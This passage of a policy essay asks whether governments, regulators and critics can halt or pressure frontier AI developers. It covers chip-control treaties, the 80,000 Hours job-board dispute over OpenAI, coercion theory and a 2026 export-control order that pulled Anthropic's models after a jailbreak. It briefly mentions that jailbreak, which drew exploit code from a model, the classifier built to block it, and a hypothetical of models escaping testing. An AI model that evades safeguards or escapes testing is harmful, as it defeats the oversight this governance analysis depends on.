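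Governments have to agree as well. If a plan is unworkable because it fails when Altman says no, the same objection applies to a plan that fails when the American president or the Chinese leadership says no. Scher and colleagues admit that, as of mid-2025, neither government was worried enough to agree to a halt. States also want to win the race, and President Trump told the United Nations in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". The comparison is a little unfair to Scher and colleagues, because a government can force a company to stop, whereas nobody can easily force the United States or China. But any plan for a worldwide halt has to win those two over or somehow defeat them, so the compulsion view mostly moves the need for consent from companies to states.

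The treaty would also work without developers' help only for a limited time. It mostly controls training, on the assumption that no existing model is catastrophically dangerous. Once such a model exists, Scher and colleagues say, governments would need more invasive measures to control its use. Officials would then again have to rely on the developer's engineers to find every copy. So the longer governments wait, the more they will need the developer's help, which strengthens the case that stopping a developer requires its cooperation.

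### How long chip control would last

Cheaper computing is manageable at first. The treaty measures chips by performance, so a chip twice as fast as an H100 would count as two H100s, and inspectors would track new chips from the factory.

Better algorithms are much harder to deal with. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, in a little over four years, a run of 10²² operations would produce what takes 10²⁴ today. To keep the same protection, governments would have to cut the limit on unmonitored chips from 16 to one within about two and a half years. Eventually ordinary home computers would be dangerous. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those, and think it would be wrong to try.

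Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, is estimated to have cut the required operations 7.2-fold on its own, equal to nearly two years of normal progress. A jump like that might give governments little warning. A different approach to AI might need so little computing power that counting chips would be useless.

The treaty's research ban is meant to address this. If it works, the threefold yearly improvement in algorithms slows down or stops, and the limits on chips keep their value for much longer. Restrictions on nuclear and chemical weapons research provide precedents. But the ban would also be the hardest part of the treaty to verify. Algorithm research is harder to detect than a data centre, which is large and uses a lot of power, because an idea can stay in someone's head or in a small experiment on 16 legal chips. Few people are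 qualified to do the research, which helps with verification only as long as people are the ones doing it. An AI that could do it for them would make a list of researchers much less useful, which is another reason Scher and colleagues want to stop before anyone builds one.

Chip control alone therefore seems likely to provide only a delay of some years. The pause in the Sanders bill would weaken in the same way if the threshold stayed at 10²⁵, because developers could train steadily better models just below it. A delay may still be valuable to anyone who expects the danger to arrive soon, particularly if governments use the time to build stronger measures.

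### What a halt would cost

Scher and colleagues concede that their treaty would give up useful AI, surrender the American lead, hurt industry and financial markets, and risk leaking secrets to foreign inspectors. They say people would keep today's models and could still build narrow systems for particular jobs. This would preserve a good deal of the benefit, but a halt lasting decades would still forgo whatever general systems might have done for medicine and science. The treaty allows for a long halt because nobody knows how long it will take to make superintelligence safe. They accept that about five years might reduce the risk substantially, but say it might not be enough.

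They also admit that a government could abuse the power to centralise computing, monitor training and track researchers. They reply that the present course is worse, since a private company might build superintelligence with little public oversight and leave perhaps one to ten people in control of it. They suggest safeguards such as narrow legal powers, transparency and control shared among several countries, and point out that governments already inspect nuclear sites and restrict some nuclear research.

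How convincing this argument is depends on whether superintelligence is coming. A few inspectors with too much power are a small problem compared with superintelligence, but if it isn't coming, the treaty would create those inspectors and prevent nothing. People who are unsure could reasonably prefer to build only the Off Switch for now, but that would still require much of the surveillance, because governments can't switch off chips they haven't found.

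The treaty may also not go far enough. It leaves the chips in existence, so a country that openly quit might build superintelligence before others could react. Destroying the chips and the plants that make them could extend the time such a country would need to a decade or more, but would sacrifice the uses of AI that the treaty is meant to protect. Scher and colleagues chose to keep the chips and rely on inspection and a willingness to enforce the rules. They accept that leaders might suspect a secret project and have to choose between trusting the treaty and racing to build superintelligence themselves.

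### Political will while the companies lobby

A company that can't legally refuse a halt may still be able to keep Congress from passing the law that orders it. Sanders told the Senate that "Big Tech oligarchs" were spending hundreds of millions of dollars on campaign contributions and lobbying. Sanders opposes the companies, and the sum alone doesn't show how many votes the money changed. But if Congress will pass only what the companies accept, a halt ordered by law still depends on their consent.

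Public opinion is the main reason to think Congress might defy AI developers. Giella cites a Politico poll in which about two in three Americans saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity, and a Gallup poll in which 70% opposed AI data centres in their area. In November, voters passed 46 of 47 measures restricting data-centre development.

These votes are weaker evidence of support for a halt than they look, because many people object to data centres for their effects on the area or the environment. In a poll that Cappelletti cites, 53% of Americans were extremely or very concerned about AI's environmental impact. A voter who wants a data centre built somewhere else has not endorsed a treaty with China. But chip control doesn't require voters to be worried about extinction. If enough places refuse data centres because of water or noise, developers will have fewer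 places to train AI.

For now, at least some of the companies would accept more regulation than the president wants, so lobbying can't be the only obstacle. Cappelletti reports that Trump's resistance to oversight has put him at odds with Altman, Amodei and Elon Musk of xAI. It's less clear what regulation the companies would accept. Casar said that some people, including in the tech industry, opposed a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. Their position fits MIRI's estimate that such a pause would gain only about six months, but it is also convenient for a company that would rather not pause. Legislators can test whether the objection is sincere by offering the industry a pause that begins only when China signs, and seeing who still objects.

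Employees of an AI developer can take a different position from its management, so legislators who want to compel the developer can get expert support from inside it without its chief executive's cooperation. The Sanders bill has endorsements from current employees of leading AI companies, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind. Scholz, who was not speaking for the company, thinks an existential catastrophe is the most likely outcome of the current path.

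## The case for opposing a developer while stating terms for renewed dealings

A treaty or a ban may take years, and campaigners have to decide how to treat the companies in the meantime. The conditional view is that they should oppose a developer by default and state the terms on which they would deal with it again. Raemon applied this view on a small scale on 3 July 2024 by asking the careers charity 80,000 Hours to stop listing OpenAI's vacancies on its job board.

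### The dispute over OpenAI's vacancies

Raemon wanted to keep diplomatic and trading relations with OpenAI but stop giving it free help. The job board seemed to be the largest channel through which people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, found jobs there. Raemon accepted that some individuals might do well to work at OpenAI if they had a plan for keeping their own judgement, but thought this took more skill and inside knowledge than a job board could select for. Safety advocates had already trusted OpenAI once and it had broken its promises, so Raemon thought the company should now have to show that good people ought to join. Raemon was less sure about Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and guessed that a disclaimer on their listings would be enough.

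In the replies to Raemon's post, Conor Barnes, who manages the board, agreed that OpenAI had behaved manipulatively and no longer trusted it to prioritise existential safety. Barnes kept the listings anyway, because the board recommends jobs and does not endorse employers. The board had already narrowed OpenAI's listings to information security and direct safety work, a small share of the jobs the company advertised. Barnes thought safety researchers could do important work there even if they had little power and lower priority than the people making the models more capable.

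This was a change, since as recently as February 2024 a member of the charity's staff had written that a job at an AI lab could be the best step for some readers "even in non-safety roles". The commenter who found this quotation had complained to the charity privately in 2023 and publicly in early 2024, and each time it had removed a single listing.

Other critics wanted more. One, an organiser of AI safety groups, considered boycotting 80,000 Hours until it put warning labels on its job board. Another argued that OpenAI is so famous that anyone who first hears of its jobs from the board is unlikely to do much for safety there. On this view, the listing would matter mainly to undecided people, who would take it as a recommendation. In updates collected under *All of Conor Barnes's Comments + Replies*, Barnes reported rewording OpenAI's description over the summer. 80,000 Hours began calling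 it a "frontier" company instead of a "leading" one, as Raemon had suggested, and said on the board that it did not necessarily recommend other jobs there.

The policy is much the same today. 80,000 Hours still says that a listing endorses the role and not the organisation. Barnes has since added that the board does not post frontier-company jobs that advance AI capabilities, or any job it considers harmful on balance. The charity's longer advice, *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, substantially updated in August 2024), concludes that "it's complicated" and warns that most jobs at these companies mainly speed up the technology. In July 2026, 80,000 Hours' *Why we're increasing the AI focus of our job board* announced that the board would drop mid-career and senior jobs in global health, animal welfare and climate change, but announced no new restriction on AI companies. Raemon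 did not secure the delisting but did get some of the smaller changes.

It is less clear how well the board can tell a real safety job from a fake one. For employers and types of role it knows, 80,000 Hours normally spends less than a minute on each vacancy. During the dispute, Barnes relied largely on OpenAI's descriptions of its teams, and said it would count against listing a team if it published no relevant safety research for about a year or rewrote its goals to focus less on safety. These are terms of a sort, but they apply to individual teams. In October 2024 a sarcastic LessWrong post, *What should OpenAI do that it hasn't already done...?*, complained that nobody could tell what the company as a whole would have to do to lose its place on the board.

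### What OpenAI could do to regain trust

Raemon did try to say what the company as a whole could do to get back into good standing:

- Altman could really leave. Raemon would find this "pretty compelling" but thought it would never happen.
- Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, other senior leaders whom the product and research teams respect, or new board members could admit how the company broke its commitments and manipulated its staff. They would also have to hold Altman, and perhaps themselves, accountable.
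- The same leaders could show that they take existential risk seriously as a technical matter, by saying what would change their strategy of scaling (building ever larger models) and by making those conditions part of decisions across the company.

Raemon would give little weight to an apology from Altman, a new safety team, or a promise to take part in regulation based on testing, because OpenAI could do all three for show.

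Some arithmetic shows why these acts differ so much. Suppose you think there is a 10% chance that OpenAI is sincere about safety. A sincere company would set up a new safety team 90% of the time, and an insincere one 60% of the time, since the team is cheap and helps with recruitment. Seeing the team should raise your estimate only to about 14%. Suppose instead that the company binds itself to stop scaling under conditions that outsiders can check. If a sincere company would do that 30% of the time and an insincere one 1% of the time, your estimate should rise to about 77%. The numbers are invented, but they show that a distrusted company can still send a believable signal, even one that most sincere companies would never send, provided that an insincere company would hardly ever send it.

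By this standard, Raemon's third item is weaker than it looks. An insincere company might well announce conditions for changing its strategy, since it could quietly rewrite them later. Admitting broken commitments has become a stronger signal since 2024, because California is now suing OpenAI over allegedly deceptive safety claims and a senior leader's admission could help the state's case. That legal risk has also made such an admission much less likely.

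### Why a threat needs an assurance

The economist Thomas Schelling gave the main theoretical reason for stating terms. In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his book on military strategy, he wrote that "the object of a threat is to give somebody a choice". "One more step and I shoot" deters someone only if they believe you won't shoot when they stop, since otherwise they gain nothing by stopping. Schelling sometimes warned his children vaguely that bad behaviour would make him angry, and the threat stopped working when one of them pointed out that he was already angry.

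The same reasoning applies to a developer under attack. Let H be what continued hostility would cost it, and C the cost of meeting the critics' terms. Let p be the chance that the hostility continues if the developer refuses, and q the chance that it continues if the developer complies. If nothing else matters to the developer, complying pays when

(p − q) × H > C

Suppose hostility would cost the developer $100 million, meeting the terms would cost $30 million, and the critics will certainly carry on if it refuses. If the developer thinks there is a 20% chance they will carry on even after it complies, complying saves an average of $80 million in hostility costs, well above the cost of the terms. At 80%, complying saves only $20 million, so the developer should refuse. If the critics will attack whatever it does, complying saves nothing, and doubling the hostility doesn't change that.

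Unconditional hostility can still work by frightening companies that have not yet been attacked and so have something to lose, or by weakening a company until it cannot build the dangerous system. *OpenAI defected, but we can take honest actions*, a 2024 LessWrong post, argued that goodwill toward OpenAI was already gone, that the company was losing about $5 billion that year and needed new money about every ten months, and that lawsuits and public pressure could make it fail. OpenAI was still releasing frontier models in 2026, so opponents probably shouldn't rely on this plan alone.

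The formula also implies that the job board could achieve little as a threat. A commenter doubted that anyone at OpenAI would worry about the listings, and Raemon agreed that safety advocates had no bargaining power. If the listings are worth almost nothing to OpenAI, then H is tiny and no choice of terms will move the company. Raemon also favored offering a way back because it is hard to be sure how hostile a situation is, and because stating what would change your mind shows onlookers that you are being fair. These are good reasons, but they concern the critics' honesty and reputation. The terms would become leverage only if someone who could seriously hurt the company adopted them, such as a regulator or a large part of its research staff.

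Another difficulty is that stopping a developer usually means getting it to give up something it is already doing. Schelling called this compellence and thought it harder than deterrence. A compellent threat needs a deadline, whereas a deterrent threat can stand indefinitely. The demand also has to specify how much is enough, which is harder with an open-ended demand like "Cooperate" than with a simple one like "Leave me alone". For AI, "train nothing above 10²⁵ operations" is a much better demand in this respect than "take safety seriously". Assurance is also harder, because someone who retreats a mile under threat has to believe that you won't then demand a second mile, and often the only evidence is your record of keeping your word.

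Some historical evidence supports the theory. Pauly (2025), in *When Do Threats Work?*, the introduction to a book on nuclear diplomacy, reports that American threats have succeeded only 18%, 29% or 31% of the time, depending on how one counts. Pauly argues that strong countries often fail because their targets expect punishment whatever they do, and that making a threat more frightening can make the assurance less believable. When the American invasion of Iraq in 2003 made the threat more credible, Libya's ruler, Muammar Qaddafi, asked for more assurances. He gave up his nuclear programme after months of American and British efforts to provide them.

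Pauly's main evidence is four countries' nuclear programmes, and a company differs from a dictatorship in many ways. The cases also show that assurance isn't always necessary. Iran cut back its weapons work in 2003 because the threat was so severe, even though nobody had tried to reassure it, but it moved part of the programme underground. Eight years after Qaddafi made his bargain, American and British aircraft helped to overthrow him.

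### Escalating in steps

Critics of a developer can't do much to punish it, but regulators can, and they have a well-known method for combining threats with a way back to cooperation. In their book *Responsive regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed that a regulator start with persuasion and get tougher only if the firm doesn't respond. Regulatory Frontlines' *Responsive regulation in practice* (2020) lists the steps as persuasion, warning letters, civil penalties, criminal penalties and loss of licence. Ayres and Braithwaite drew the steps as a pyramid because most cases should end near the bottom.

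Suppose a law requires licensed developers to report every time a model escapes from testing, and one developer has hidden two escapes.

| Step | What the regulator does | How the developer gets back down |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Explains why the reports matter and asks for them | Files the reports |
| Warning letter | Sets a deadline and names the fine that will follow | Files them before the deadline |
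| Civil penalty | Fines the company for every further day | Files them and lets inspectors compare them with its own logs |
| Criminal penalty | Prosecutes an executive who signed a false report | Corrects the record and removes the executive from safety decisions, though the prosecution continues |
| Loss of licence | Forbids further frontier training | Reapplies after a period of clean inspections |

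Suppose the developer ignores the request and the letter, then gives in after three weeks of fines. The regulator stops the fines, inspects the developer monthly for six months, and then returns to ordinary reporting if it finds nothing. If the developer hides a third escape, the regulator can start with a fine, since it has already tried persuasion.

Responsive regulation begins by trusting the firm, whereas the conditional view begins with opposition, but the two are compatible if the developer has already lost that trust. Raemon thought this was roughly OpenAI's position in 2024. A new company with no record of broken promises should probably be trusted at first.

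The method depends on the force available at the top of the pyramid. In *Responsive Regulation and Taxation* (2007), Braithwaite argues that most taxpayers respond to persuasion and education while knowing that the authority could use force. A campaign group that asks a developer to change but has no way to compel it takes only the first step. The Sanders bill would supply something like the last step, since developers would need a charter that the government could presumably withhold.

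In a passage quoted in Regulatory Frontlines' *Responsive regulation (2)* (2020), Braithwaite says the theory is influential because punishment and persuasion each sometimes work and sometimes backfire. On a web page about *responsive regulation*, Braithwaite lists several studies as evidence that the approach is effective, including a systematic review of what deters corporate crime. But Braithwaite helped invent the approach and chose the studies, and a company's missed disclosures are very different from an AI that could kill everyone. Gradual escalation gives the firm several chances to fail, so it suits violations that a regulator can survive and learn from. If a model is about to do something irreversible, the regulator should order a halt immediately and offer terms for renewed dealings afterwards.

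### Who can call off the pressure

A developer considering giving in will want to know who can promise that the pressure will end. Raemon could promise only Raemon's own good opinion, and in return for most of the listed acts offered only to reconsider. 80,000 Hours could speak only for its job board. Neither could bind the commenter on Raemon's post who wanted every AI lab banned and talented young people kept out of technical AI work altogether. Even if OpenAI met all of Raemon's terms, that person would keep campaigning, consistent with those aims.

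Pauly uses the term "spoilers" for people who can punish a target regardless of what the main negotiator promises. Pauly also identifies entangled demands as a problem. In the 1970s and 1980s, South Africa's leaders refused to sign the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty partly because they expected sanctions over apartheid to continue even if they signed. Before the 2015 agreement with Iran, the United States separated its nuclear demands and sanctions from those over missiles and foreign policy.

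AI critics could copy this without agreeing on everything. Each group would attach its own condition to the one thing it controls. The job board could say which changes at OpenAI would reopen its wider listings, and a regulator could say which reports would end a fine. Neither would have to promise that everybody else will stop complaining. Those complaints might continue, but the developer would get something definite for each concession. A regulator is best placed to do this because it can put its terms in a legal document, and a court can hold the regulator to them.

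Critics can also destroy the incentive by changing the terms. Pauly's *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage* (2025), the conclusion of the same book, describes how this happened before the Pacific War. In August 1941 Japan offered significant concessions to end American oil sanctions. President Roosevelt added two more conditions, then ten more demands in November, and Japan's leaders concluded that the sanctions would never end. Pauly admits that no theory of coercion fully explains a fanatical government's decision to attack. Similarly, armed groups attack civilians less after the International Criminal Court indicts people linked to them, but return to their old level of violence if the court doesn't lift the indictments.

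AI safety critics have an unusually good excuse for changing their terms, because the technology keeps changing. Safeguards that would have been adequate for OpenAI's models in 2024 may be inadequate for models that can escape testing and hack another company. Critics should say in advance what would reopen the terms, such as a new capability or a concealed incident, and honour the existing bargain until then. A developer may dislike those conditions, but it can tell them apart from an excuse to keep punishing it.

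The terms also have to be acceptable to the person deciding. Asking Altman to leave OpenAI as a condition of better relations gives him very little reason to want them. The demand makes more sense as advice to the board. Pauly finds some support for the idea that dropping the most extreme demands, such as regime change, makes a deal more likely. Anyone who thinks Altman is the main danger can reasonably keep the demand, but should then expect to need someone who can remove him.

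### Whether a way back invites manipulation

Schelling's advice to make terms clear conflicts with Raemon's fear that OpenAI would exploit clear terms. Raemon chose not to spell out more examples because a company that knows exactly what critics want can supply the easiest version of it, collect the good publicity, and carry on as before.

Even good terms can erode gradually. Schelling gives the example of a child whose parent has forbidden it to go in the water. The child sits on the bank with its feet in the water, then stands up, then wades about without going deeper, and soon the parent is shouting at it not to swim out of sight. Similarly, a developer that has promised a month of safety testing might take three weeks for a minor update, then two for a larger one, and no single step would seem worth a public fight. Schelling suggests that an occasional unreasonable reaction to a small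 violation can discourage this. To follow that suggestion, critics of AI companies would have to object loudly the first time the testing period shrinks and accept looking petty.

It also helps to restore first whatever is easiest to withdraw again. 80,000 Hours can remove a company's job listing the day after either side breaks its word. A researcher who has spent three years improving OpenAI's models can't undo that work, and people may remember a public endorsement long after its author withdraws it. So a developer that meets some of the terms might get its listings back within weeks, but should wait much longer for a public endorsement.

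Refusing ever to deal with OpenAI again has a downside if the company really is likely to build dangerous AI. Barnes's point about security staff is the clearest example, since a stolen model is bad for everyone, whatever one thinks of the company. Raemon thought OpenAI should find its own security people, but admitted to having no conclusive argument for this. There may be a stronger case for taking a job that helps guard the model weights than for taking one that adds to the company's reputation for safety research.

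### How this differs from the other two views

People who hold the cooperation view value good relations with a developer because they expect to need its help later. People who hold the conditional view would give up some access and goodwill now, hoping to get better terms or at least to avoid helping a company that is misbehaving. This could be a mistake if the decisive weeks come soon, because the critics may have lost their contacts and gained nothing. But contacts that the company would cut off over criticism may not be much use in those weeks either.

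Supporters of compulsion can see all this signalling as a distraction. A commenter on *OpenAI defected, but we can take honest actions* argued that if the state will really arrest the executives, the signals campaigners send them don't matter. That is right about campaigners, who have good reason to spend more effort on legislators than on OpenAI's opinion of its critics. The argument is less convincing about the state, because officials who order a halt still need the company to reveal every copy of the weights. Iraq in the 1990s is a discouraging precedent. Pauly uses recordings of meetings held by Saddam Hussein's government to show that it admitted only what it thought its opponents already knew. It came to believe that no amount of honesty would end the sanctions. An engineer who finds a forgotten copy of a banned model will be much more likely to report it if the law treats people who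 report copies more leniently than people who conceal them.

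## Whether a developer that refuses can be stopped

In June 2026 the American government made Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, a few hours after the company had declined to do so voluntarily. This is the best example so far of stopping a frontier developer without its consent, though the government blocked only a release. Other attempts to make a developer do something have had different results. OpenAI limited a release at officials' request, Anthropic resisted the Pentagon for months, and OpenAI's board removed its chief executive in 2023 but reinstated him within five days.

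| Episode | Who acted, and with what power | What stopped | How long it lasted | Cooperation used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | Commerce Department, under export-control law | All customers' access to both models | 18 days | Compliance, after Anthropic withheld consent |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6, June 2026 | The administration, by request | Public release, though selected partners had access | 12 days until approval | Consent, with a threat in the background |
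| Pentagon contract dispute, from February 2026 | Pentagon and president, as customers | Government use of Anthropic's models | Still in court that summer | None, since Anthropic kept refusing |
| Removal of Sam Altman, November 2023 | OpenAI's board, by its authority over the chief executive | Altman's employment | Five days | The board needed its staff's compliance and lost it |

### The order of 12 June

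Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model that is extremely good at hacking. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against hacking, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few partners who defend computer systems. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to Anthropic who said that the company had notified the government of the launch several times and that nobody had objected.

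Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak on Thursday 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else, and that they referred him to the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. According to Axios, at least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning.

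The government first sought Anthropic's consent. Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade the company to pull the model, and at 1 p.m. they gave it 90 minutes to do so. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argued that the jailbreak was narrow. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports two accounts. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said that officials had asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model and that he refused. A source familiar with Anthropic said the company had heard nothing about a national security threat before the ultimatum. The deadline passed and the models remained available.

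At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to get a licence before letting any foreign national use either model, whether abroad, in the United States or on Anthropic's own staff. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationalities, so it switched both models off for everybody. Willison's blog post *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) includes a log from a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute. The first failure came at 9:59 p.m., less than five hours after the letter arrived.

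The government got the product taken off sale about a day after Jassy's call. That speed weakens the argument that governments would be too slow in the decisive weeks, but in this case the government had been warned and only had to stop sales.

### An untested legal basis

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, describes the two legal grounds Lutnick cited. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that lets the Commerce Department impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets the department privately tell a company that particular exports need a licence, if there is an unacceptable risk of the goods reaching military intelligence agencies in countries such as China and Russia.

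Exporters call such a notice an "is-informed" letter. The department has often sent these letters to American chip companies about specific customers in China, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains. A letter covering every foreigner, including those living in the United States, had no precedent.

Mayer Brown points out two other ways in which Lutnick's use of export controls was new. He applied them to the model itself, without identifying which controlled goods anyone would need it to make, whereas an earlier rule, which the Trump administration had chosen not to enforce, covered a model's weights. He also treated using a model over the internet as an export, although the department had published opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not one. A bill before Congress would give the department power over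 remote access, which suggests that at least some legislators think it doesn't have that power yet.

Experts disagree about how serious these problems are. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) considered the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the think tank LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". Bullock also raised a free speech concern, because courts have sometimes protected published computer code. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog discussed whether Lutnick could have argued instead that each of a model's answers is an export, but noted that he had restricted the models, not particular answers.

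Shortly before the order, a writer at Just Security had predicted that courts would immediately frustrate any AI model permit system that lacked plausible backing in statute. Anthropic didn't test this prediction, since it obeyed the order and negotiated. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order, but the government lifted the controls within three weeks.

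So a developer may obey a legally doubtful order within hours, but nobody knows whether this order would have survived a determined court challenge. Anthropic had strong reasons not to bring one. It had recently raised money at a $965 billion valuation and filed to go public, and its executives faced possible criminal penalties. A company that obeys an order it might defeat in court is cooperating more than it has to. If a future halt rests on equally weak law, it will need some of the same restraint from the developer.

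### What the government was worried about

Lutnick's letter gave no reason why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Officials and journalists later offered several explanations.

The main concern was the jailbreak. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that an administration official said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security, perhaps within a few weeks. Nolan cites a Semafor report that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak, but Anthropic said the White House had never raised this.

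The government also had an older grievance against Anthropic, which had added about 50 names to the government-approved list of 111 trusted organisations that would get Mythos. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that one of the additions was a South Korean telecoms firm that officials suspected of ties to China. The National Security Agency was already pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

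Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau responsible for export controls, told Congress in July that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks" and not on a phone call (S&P Global, 2026). He confirmed in the same testimony that other departments had not reviewed the order. The lack of review presumably helped it come quickly.

The evidence of danger looks weak in retrospect. Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to find software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that many less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model Anthropic tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit. Anthropic had shown Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, a security executive, who told Axios that the researchers had asked the questions ordinary defenders would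 ask.

Anthropic has an interest in this conclusion. If it is right, the government recalled a product used by hundreds of millions of people over something that older models could already do. That should worry people who hope the state will recognise a truly dangerous model. But a regulator that acts within a day will sometimes be wrong, and losing a product for three weeks does little harm compared with a catastrophe. False alarms will do more harm if they become common, because companies and courts will lose patience with them.

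### The terms on which the models returned

On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to certain trusted organisations and to its own foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes him as writing that the company's engagement had "yielded significant progress". He lifted all the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 went back on sale the next day.

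By then Anthropic had worked with the government to train a new classifier, a small AI system that watches a conversation and blocks dangerous requests. It blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks more harmless programming questions than before. Anthropic committed itself to:

- giving the government expanded early access to models that materially advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards
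- telling officials quickly about serious jailbreaks and misuse
- providing staff and computing power for joint research
- working on a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

In a letter seen by Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters, Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". The second condition is the sort of assurance that Schelling recommends, because it ties punishment to something the company controls. The first condition removes much of that assurance, since Anthropic could keep every commitment and still lose its models. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) also appears to treat the matter as unsettled.

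The government got more help from Anthropic after coercing it than it had before. This counts against the claim that hostility makes a developer less cooperative, at least when the hostility comes from someone who can shut down the developer's best product. Coercion may still reduce cooperation later. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the order could discourage AI companies from being open with the government. Anthropic had told officials about its launch plans and its list of partners, and the list became one of their complaints against it, so another developer might tell them less.

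In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said that the state should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent and fair process set out in statute, but objected that this order didn't follow one. A developer can therefore agree in advance to a system of compulsion and still refuse the first time the government uses it. Advance agreement is worth getting, but it doesn't guarantee that the developer will accept a particular order.

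### OpenAI's agreement to limit GPT-5.6

The government had already planned a less coercive procedure. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June, required several departments to set up a classified process for measuring AI models' hacking abilities. Models above a threshold would count as "covered frontier models", and developers could voluntarily give the government access to them for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. The order expressly did not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", but ten days after it was signed, Anthropic needed a licence.

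OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone, but at the government's request it released the model only to a small group of partners on 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline. Altman called this "bad news". OpenAI said it did not think such a process should "become the long-term default", as RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) records. The administration approved a broad launch on 8 July.

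OpenAI consented in the sense that no order compelled it. But the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the company had surely noticed what happened to Anthropic. Kessler made the connection himself when he told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't follow the voluntary route. A person familiar with the matter told Axios that companies "will not screw with the White House".

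OpenAI's response fits a credible threat quite well. Once the government had stopped one developer, it could get the next one to hold back by asking. The first use of force may therefore be the hardest, and other developers' later consent may depend more on the threat of force than on good relations. Two cases in one month are limited evidence, however, and OpenAI gave up only a couple of weeks of sales.

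The center, a progressive think tank, considers the result dangerous because so much of it is secret. The administration reportedly completed its voluntary framework in early August but refused to publish it. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) pointed out in October that the public still didn't know which models the framework covered, who had access to it, or whether it prevented developers from sharing models with other governments. The center's article, also by Conner, warns that a president could use such powers to favour political allies or a company in which he had invested. It still accepts that a president may need a temporary power to restrict a model, and calls for Congress to create one subject to court oversight and disclosure.

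### Anthropic against the Pentagon

The Pentagon had less success with Anthropic than the Commerce Department did. The Pentagon wanted a contract allowing it to use the company's models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to sign without exceptions for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans.

On 27 February 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label no American business had received before. Military contractors could no longer use Anthropic's models in their work for the Pentagon. President Trump then told every federal agency to stop using them. Tillipman (2026) notes that the military reportedly kept using Anthropic's Claude in operations in Iran even as the Pentagon blacklisted the company. OpenAI reached a deal with the Pentagon at about the same time.

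Anthropic challenged the designation in court. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had rejected the company's petition to change it. The administration was still defending the designation in federal court later that summer.

The Pentagon used much weaker leverage than Lutnick did. It could refuse to buy from Anthropic and discourage its own suppliers from buying, but Anthropic had many other customers, and its latest funding round, for $65 billion, closed after the dispute began. When Lutnick threatened penalties for serving foreign customers, Anthropic gave in the same evening. The Pentagon also wanted Anthropic to permit something it thought wrong, while Lutnick wanted it to stop selling something, which is easier to do in good conscience and easier to reverse.

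In February the state was trying to remove a developer's restrictions on dangerous uses of AI. A government strong enough to halt a reckless company can also pressure a careful one, so a plan that gives officials more power to compel developers needs some way to keep them from using it to remove such restrictions.

The dispute also makes the June order harder to interpret. Dean Ball, who briefly served in the Trump administration, could not tell whether the export controls were an attack on Anthropic in particular or "extreme national-security hawkery". Sacks denied that the order had any connection with the Pentagon. If the dispute did influence the order, the order is weaker evidence that the same officials would act against a developer they liked. OpenAI, which had much better relations with the administration, received a request rather than an order.

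### OpenAI's board and its staff

The strongest evidence that a developer can resist comes from November 2023. OpenAI's board controlled the company through a non-profit, and its members owed their duty to the non-profit's mission, not to investors. They had clear authority to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. On 17 November, four of the six directors removed him, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Greg Brockman, the chairman, lost his seat and resigned from the company the same day.

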